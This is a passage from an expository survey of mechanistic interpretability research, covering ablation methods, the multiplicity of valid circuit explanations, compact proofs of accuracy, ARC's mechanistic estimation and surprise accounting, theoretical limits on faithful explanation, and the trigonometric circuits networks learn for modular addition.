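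More careful measurement would not remove all of these differences, because different ablations can test different tasks. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew its algorithm. The model calculates, at each point in a text, what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the calculation, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and changes nothing. The connection is therefore part of the circuit if keeping track of positions is part of the task, but not if the researcher takes the positions for granted.

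A researcher should use zero ablation to find out why GPT-2 predicts a name at all, but mean ablation is better for finding out how it predicts the right name, given that it will output one. A faithfulness score supports a claim only for the prompts, measure and replacement values used to compute it.

Later work found similar problems in other circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect. Makou and colleagues found that a circuit can seem up to 85 percentage points more accurate if researchers keep every outgoing connection of its components instead of only those in the circuit.

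### One network, thousands of explanations

Even if researchers agree on a test, more than one explanation may pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check very large numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

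They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

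A made-up network shows how the same neurons can have several interpretations. One neuron's activation is the number of inputs that are 1, a second neuron's activation is the number of inputs that are 0, and the output is the smaller of the two. For the inputs 0 and 1, the activations are 1 and 1, so the output is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1, the activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 0.

Suppose one researcher interprets any activation above 0 as "true". She reads one neuron as "at least one input is 1" and the other as "at least one input is 0", and says the network outputs 1 when both are true. A colleague interprets only an activation of 2 as "true". He reads the same neurons as "both inputs are 1" and "both inputs are 0", and says the network outputs 1 when neither is true. Both accounts are correct for all four possible inputs.

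An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. If we copy the first neuron's activation from the run on 1 and 1 into the run on 0 and 1, the activations become 2 and 1, and the network outputs 1. The first researcher predicted 1, while her colleague predicted 0 because "both inputs are 1" is now true.

The two totals that Méloux and colleagues report are not equally strong evidence that rival explanations can both pass. The 45,543 interpretations only had to fit the activations that the network produces on its test data, so swaps might eliminate many of them. The 159 placements had already passed the swap test. Some of these placements may not conflict, even though the paper counts one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If a network copies a value from one layer to the next, both layers hold it. The finding that two different algorithms achieved perfect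 scores in one network is harder to dismiss.

Larger networks had more rival explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but they stopped falling after four gates.

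They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't check all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different account of what a network does.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

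So far, each variable has matched a group of neurons. Because networks often spread a feature over many neurons, researchers also use a method called distributed alignment search. It trains a map that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. During training, researchers swap one coordinate, convert the result back into activations, and adjust the map so that the effects of the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

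The map itself may perform the computation that researchers want to find in the network. Suppose that a layer of the adding network holds the three inputs and hasn't added any of them. A map can express the first two numbers as their sum and their difference. For (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is 1. We replace the sum with 9, taken from (4, 5, 6), and leave the difference at 1. Converting back gives the layer 4, 5 and 3. The network then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts, even though only the map added the first two numbers separately.

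That map is linear, meaning that it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be as complex as one likes. They proved that it can then match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
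- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If a layer contains all the information about the input, a complex enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that make the network produce the right output. The map has to store this information for every case, much like a lookup table. With such a map, a perfect score is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

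The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for identifying indirect objects against Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm chooses between two names based on the order in which they appear. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

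Some findings of causal abstraction can still be informative despite these results. Most researchers use linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps with one set of names and tested them with another, the maps scored poorly. Maps that captured a general procedure for handling names should have worked on new ones. But the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on such sentences would not have revealed the failure.

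The dilemma in the paper's title is how much to restrict the map. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other form, and there is good evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. But if any map is allowed, the test can't rule out any explanation. Nobody has found a principled restriction between these two extremes.

### Different circuits for the same computation

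Méloux and colleagues left open whether large models have as many explanations as the small ones they studied. Makou and colleagues addressed part of this question in 2026 with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. They used a standard automatic method that goes through the connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. In each model, they ran it three times on each of four groups of words, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits in total.

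The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from words of similar frequency shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either one, compared with 36.6% for words of different frequency. This small but consistent gap might be evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

Further tests gave no reliable evidence of this. Connections that the search had found for only one group of words improved performance on the other groups almost as much. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without disrupting the task. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished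 the two rules.

These 75 circuits appear to be different samples from one mechanism with many redundant connections, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the mechanism or all of them as rival explanations. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

This is more encouraging than the XOR results, but narrower in scope. The experiments compared circuits, not the algorithms people might use to interpret them, so two researchers could agree on every connection and still disagree about what the components compute. The study also didn't look for specialised features inside the components.

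### Living with rival explanations

One response is to make the tests stricter. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that a network stores the relevant features linearly. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network. If the search scores as well there, its result on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and give causal grounds for anything it leaves out.

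Another response is to accept explanations that let people predict and control a network's behaviour, even if they aren't unique. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics argued that its swaps can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network normally works. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and change the network's behaviour. That reply may be enough for an engineer who only wants to correct a model's answers.

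The pragmatic response is less helpful to someone who needs to know how a model will behave in new circumstances. The two researchers who interpreted the made-up XOR network agreed about every ordinary input, so their accounts would have been equally useful until someone changed an activation. Rival explanations of a language model could likewise give the same predictions for every prompt in a test set but different predictions for a kind of prompt that nobody had tried. The pragmatic response therefore works only to the extent that the tests resemble the situations in which people will rely on the explanation.

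Méloux and colleagues also discuss combining several criteria, as neuroscientists do, so that an explanation must hold at more than one level of description and survive different kinds of experiment. This helps because the tests have different weaknesses. Testing for completeness revealed gaps in a circuit that testing for faithfulness had missed, and a map that passed on new sentences failed on new names. Méloux and colleagues don't show that any combination would leave only one explanation, and they think this may be impossible. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish them.

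## How short can an accurate explanation be?

When two explanations pass the same tests, most people would prefer the shorter one. But length is a fair standard only if it also counts mistakes, since "the network does something" is very short. The minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models, adds two quantities:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections

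The corrections are whatever someone would need, besides the rule, to recover the data exactly. Both lengths are in bits.

The faulty device should display the larger of two digits but shows 0 for three of the 100 pairs. A table of its outputs contains 100 digits at about 3.3 bits each, or 332 bits. If "display the larger digit" takes 40 bits in some agreed language, and the three exceptions add about 21 bits, as before, then the rule and its corrections take about 61 bits, less than a fifth of the table's length. Each further fault adds to the corrections. If the device showed a random wrong digit for about 60 of the pairs, the rule with its corrections would be as long as the table, so stating the rule would be pointless.

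The 61 bits describe what the device displays, but a reader can't tell from them whether the description is right. She could check it by trying all 100 pairs, or by opening the device and finding a part that compares digits. The second way might take much less work, and the amount of work saved is another measure of how good an explanation is.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They judge the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is worthless. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof that would be reasonable.

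Each proof has two parts. One is an argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The other is a record of that calculation for one network. The record is by far the longer, so the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the calculation as a verifier, a program that takes the weights and an explanation from any source and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

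The networks were small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers. They took four whole numbers between 0 and 63 as input and were trained to output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and on average they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. (A further 604 networks covered other values of K.) The researchers worked out how one network did the task, then confirmed that the rest did it the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of their order in the sequence, and then copies what it attends to. In the sequence 12, 40, 9, 41, the 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 40 and vastly more than the other two, so the network outputs 41.

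The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The brute-force strategy ignores it. The "cubic" strategy relies on the head averaging what it attends to. Because of this averaging, if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases to check is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The other 100 strategies are even shorter, and some of them treat attention as depending only on a number's size.

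Whenever a strategy skips a detail, the proof has to allow for the worst value that detail could have, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. By contrast, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside their GPT-2 circuit with averages.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
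| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Using a little knowledge of the network's structure made the proof about 4 million times shorter and reduced the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further reduced the guaranteed accuracy much more.

The last two rows differ only in whether the proof groups terms that vary together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 for one input and 10 and 0 for another. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gives a bound of 0, because it combines parts from two different inputs. Grouping the terms avoids this and adds almost no work, but someone has to know which terms vary together.

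The last column shows what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality, which is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely after accepting the structure that the proof relies on. For brute force, these numbers are the scores for each of the 64 answers on every sequence. Proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter, and Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding. Some link was inevitable, because the researchers used what they understood to shorten the proofs.

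Their evidence about faithfulness is more independent. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for those of the 151 networks whose attention depended more exactly on size alone, although this accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the strategy with the clearest trend. The researchers failed to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they did not understand how the network copies 64 numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions.

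### Shorter than what?

Each of these networks has 8,320 weights. The cubic proof takes about 4,000 times that many operations, so it is no more compact than the weights themselves.

But the weights file is the wrong baseline, because it doesn't state that the network nearly always picks the largest number, which is the fact that needs explaining. Someone who has only the weights can establish that fact by running the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes 140 trillion operations. Those runs are the straightforward explanation of the ability. Another explanation can be much longer than the weights and still avoid nearly all of that computation.

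Conversely, a shorter description of the weights may not make the network's behaviour any easier to work out. A program can generate endless practice sequences for a task like this one, so the training code and the random starting seed might fit on a page and determine every weight. But anyone using that page to find the network's accuracy would still have to repeat the training and then run the network on every sequence. Prasetya objects that a classifier's 11 million weights are too many premises, but the number of premises matters less than the work it takes to get from them to the behaviour.

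### Small errors that add up

The table that sets the head's attention is the product of several grids of weights. Replacing the table with its main pattern introduces only a small error. Simplifying each grid separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation, and each of those errors is small too. But nobody knows how the errors combine, so a proof has to assume that they all reinforce one another. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The guarantee also depends heavily on the method used to limit the leftover errors. With one shortcut, it was 63% under a careful method and 0.0003% under a crude one.

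A simpler case shows why the gap is so large. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 in magnitude but can reach 100. In a deep network, each layer also acts on the errors of the layers before it, so the worst case can grow much faster than the typical one.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, researchers could understand every network component that has a recognisable function and still be unable to prove much about the whole network. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case.

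### Explanations that compete with a random sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, aims to estimate how a network typically behaves. Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, so people estimate its average performance from a random sample. ARC wants explanations that can produce estimates at least as good.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. This conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the program has to do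 well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The program must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces the estimate from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. ARC hasn't formally defined the word but gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output over its 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, and then the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the others.

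The practical motive is to estimate the risk of rare disasters. A model might cause a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

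ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations. They could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as a program can use them. If understanding requires a person to grasp an explanation, ARC's programme could succeed completely without anyone understanding a network. It would still save work over the brute-force baseline, which is the kind of compactness Gross and colleagues measure.

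The most advanced results are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Their algorithm carries a summary of all the inputs from layer to layer instead of running individual inputs through the network. The summary contains the average of each activation, how pairs of activations vary together and, in more detailed versions, how far the overall distribution of activations departs from a bell curve.

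For a network *n* neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that when the network is wide enough and the required error small enough, their best algorithm takes time proportional to only *n*/ε². In experiments with a width of 256, it was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700, but the algorithm's error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer.

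ARC treats this as the first step of something like a proof by induction. In the next step, a program would track the network's training and update the explanation as each piece of structure appears. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests treating the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which amounts to compressing them. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) says the goal is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, and developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate. The guarantees don't yet extend to trained networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers.

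A more ambitious conjecture was refuted in December 2026. ARC had hoped that some mechanistic estimate would always beat sampling by a small but definite margin. Researchers could then have searched for estimates with that margin without defining "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling. But it makes a simple formal substitute for the principle less likely, so the programme still depends on researchers' judgement about what counts as an explanation.

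### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain trained networks, starting with tiny ones. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most take a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest.

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network. Like minimum description length, the method adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once one has the explanation. A check that had two equally likely outcomes counts as one bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

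The simplest case is a network with ten weights that takes two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ is positive or negative, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and take different values in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer is always right only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal, and they agree only to about 1 part in 2,048. The network should therefore fail about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 tries, which matches its actual error rate.

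| What the researchers checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation gives the right error rate, so almost no surprise remains. Training probably had to make *a*₀ and *a*₁ nearly equal to get such good results, so 40 bits of selection is plausible, and ARC considers the network understood.

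Checking every region works only because there are so few, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, but they had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

They don't understand the next one they studied closely, which has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They did find out what some of its 16 neurons do. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far, using the identity

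ReLU(*a* − *b*) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b*

If *b* is the record and *a* is the new number, this is how much the record rises. Other neurons track the largest number with one position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could interpret only five of the original network's neurons, and most of the others had too many strong connections to separate. They couldn't derive the 95.3% figure from what they knew.

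Kästner and Crook regard rebuilding a mechanism as strong evidence of understanding it. Here, the researchers built a better network than the original without being able to explain the original. The hand-built network follows a clean rule, but an explanation of the trained one must also cover its mistakes, which may take up most of the explanation. ARC thinks matching a random sample on this network would be a major breakthrough. People have fully explained a few other small networks, including the one that does clock arithmetic, but ARC thinks the field is not close to doing the same for AlgZoo.

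### Counting the cost of parts and labels

Surprise accounting and compact proofs measure how well an explanation accounts for a network's performance, but not whether a person could follow it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues try to measure both.

In one account, a network is a wiring diagram together with the function that each box computes. An interpretation gives every box a description that people can understand. The description someone would give a box based on its place in the diagram must agree with the one they would give after studying what the box does. Otherwise, a box could be labelled "grammar" just because it sits where a grammar module ought to be. The descriptions must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each box's function to within a chosen margin of error, which excludes correct but empty descriptions such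 as "a mathematical function".

Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation's complexity by its length, and its faithfulness by the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour. They add the two lengths, as in minimum description length. Statisticians usually minimise this sum because they can't tell how much of their noisy data a model should fit. Researchers who have a network's weights know exactly what it computes, so they can fix how faithful the explanation has to be and look for the shortest one that qualifies. This avoids some of the arbitrary trade-offs on the Pareto frontier.

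The length of an explanation is hard to measure directly, but the paper proves that it is at most the sum of two other lengths. The first is the length needed to describe the diagram and its boxes, and the second is the length needed to relate the boxes to ideas people already have. Researchers can often shorten the first by redrawing the diagram without changing what the network does. For example, a single box that recognises ten animals in ten colours might use a table with 100 entries. Two separate boxes, one for the animal and one for the colour, need only ten entries each, plus a little extra wiring.

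Redrawing the diagram shortens the explanation only if it saves more bits on the diagram than it adds to the description of what the boxes mean. If new boxes save 500 bits but correspond to nothing familiar and take 700 more bits to describe, the explanation becomes 200 bits longer. Gauderis and colleagues call this condition the parsimony criterion. It makes the earlier point about zip archives precise.

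The criterion is hard to apply because the effort of interpretation depends on the reader, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The paper proves that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. But to choose such a code, researchers would already have to know what makes a network easy to interpret. They currently guess that networks are easier to interpret when they have few active parts, few dimensions or a clear hierarchy. The paper doesn't test these guesses experimentally.

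### A proof that something has to give

All these methods search for short explanations, but a large model may not have one. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* by Suzuki and Wang (2026) proves that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness.

Their definitions are broad. An AI system is anything on a computer that assigns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) to each output *y* given an input *x*. Its performance is good if −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) is small on average, which means that it gives high probability to the outputs that actually occur. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate every one of the system's probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. To be interpretable, an explanation must at least be short. The environment is complex if *C*(*y* | *x*)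 is large on average, where *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. This quantity is called Kolmogorov complexity. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the theorem is

average of −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of *C*(*y* | *x*)

Someone with a complete explanation of the system's probabilities can assign shorter code words to likelier outputs, so that an output *y* takes about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation and the code word together work as a program that produces *y* from *x*, and no such program can be shorter than *C*(*y* | *x*). If a typical answer has a complexity of 5,000 bits and its code word takes 1,000, the explanation needs at least 4,000.

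The theorem is sound, but it rules out less than its title suggests. Suppose the correct output is always a series of 1,000 fair coin flips. The environment is complex by this definition, yet "every flip is fair" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible system. This is consistent with the theorem because even the best system assigns a tiny probability to each series, so its performance doesn't count as good. The limit therefore applies only where outputs are complex but a good enough system can predict them. Suzuki and Wang argue that such cases exist, but concede that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is.

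The limit is also modest for a single answer. A program can produce *y* by simply containing it, so *C*(*y* | *x*) can't be much greater than the length of *y*. For a chatbot's two-page reply, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than two pages. It could require a far longer explanation of everything the chatbot does, since one could treat a million prompts as a single input and all the replies as a single output. How much longer depends on how much the replies have in common, which the theorem doesn't specify.

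Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use. Few researchers in mechanistic interpretability would object, since circuits and dictionaries of features are already approximate. They would want to know how much shorter an explanation becomes if it may be wrong 1% or 5% of the time, but the theorem covers only explanations that are never wrong. It also ignores running time, so a short program that takes centuries to run counts as a short explanation, though it would be a very long one by the standard of Gross and colleagues.

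### Pessimism and optimism about large models

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly that neural networks are like the weather and the brain, complex systems in which so many parts interact that the behaviour of the whole doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They doubt that anyone could compress an enormous model's workings into an account a person could understand, and they would rather study higher-level patterns.

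The comparison gives us reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that short explanations are impossible. Some systems with vast numbers of interacting parts have short higher-level descriptions, such as the gas law. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this, since they recommend looking for such descriptions. Their argument therefore counts mainly against building an explanation up from individual weights and neurons. It has less force against the mechanistic but fairly abstract kind of account that Kästner and Crook hope for.

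In their work on the philosophy of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if something like their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. In the weak form that Gauderis and colleagues adopt, the principle holds that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour, provided that the knowledge implicit in the system is within a certain class of complexity. The reasoning is that networks often solve a problem using the same regularities that people use to understand it. For example, wheels and windows are useful to both networks and people for recognising cars.

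The principle is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem because it is about most of the important behaviour, not all behaviour. It is only a conjecture, and its wording makes it hard to refute. If nobody can understand something a model does, a defender can reply that the behaviour wasn't important or that the model's knowledge was too complex to be in the class. To make the principle testable, researchers would have to decide in advance which behaviour matters, as Gross and colleagues did when they chose to explain accuracy on a specific task.

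Failing to find a short explanation of a network's behaviour is weak evidence that none exists. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so there is no general way to show that a description is the shortest possible. ARC's trouble with the network of 432 weights might mean that the network's behaviour has no short explanation, or only that the researchers haven't found one. It is easier to show that a short explanation exists, because finding one that passes the tests is enough.

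## When does a network follow one rule, and when many special cases?

A short explanation of how a small transformer does clock arithmetic (where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock) has passed demanding tests. Large language models can also add, but researchers disagree about whether they use one general procedure or many special-case rules. Arithmetic is therefore a good place to study when training produces one rule and when it produces many.

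### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to do modular addition, which here meant adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

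The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and went through this set 40,000 times. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by adding angles. The position of a number *a* consists of two values, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, so each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a full turn. The network combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

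cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

On a 12-hour clock, with 30 degrees to the hour, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. For 8 + 6, the identities give

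cosine: (−0.5 × −1) − (−0.87 × 0) = 0.5

sine: (−0.87 × −1) + (−0.5 × 0) = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The score for 2 is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1, while the score for 3 is (0.5 × 0) + (0.87 × 1) = 0.87.

With 113 positions, the scores are much closer. Whichever single frequency a network uses, some wrong answer scores more than 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could produce a mistake. This network adds the scores from five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too high by 1 scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 at these frequencies. If all five count equally, its total is about −2, compared with 5 for the right answer.

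Several experiments supported this account. Simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency, closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with the formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the five frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved the predictions.

Once they knew the frequencies, the researchers could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. For the first 1,400 passes, it hardly used them and memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the circular mechanism grew steadily, but accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy jumped only after that, as training removed what remained of the memorised answers. The likely cause is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions that work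 with small weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, these networks never grokked.

### Clocks, pizzas and permutations

Small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a divisor of 59. They called the method above the Clock, and they found another, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed in advance. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages their positions instead of adding their angles.

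On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the point halfway between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum. The directions of 1 and 7 are 30 and 210 degrees, and doubling either one leads to 60 degrees, or two o'clock. But 4 and 10 also add up to 2, and the point halfway between them is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The method therefore fails on opposite numbers and is unreliable on nearly opposite ones.

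The trained network had this weakness. Its score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. On any one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Some other networks used no circle, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of this task.

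Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the computation in which the network applies the trigonometric identities. They add that Yip and colleagues explained the corresponding step of the Pizza method in 2024. There, the MLP layer doubles the angle by a form of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips, with each neuron supplying one strip.

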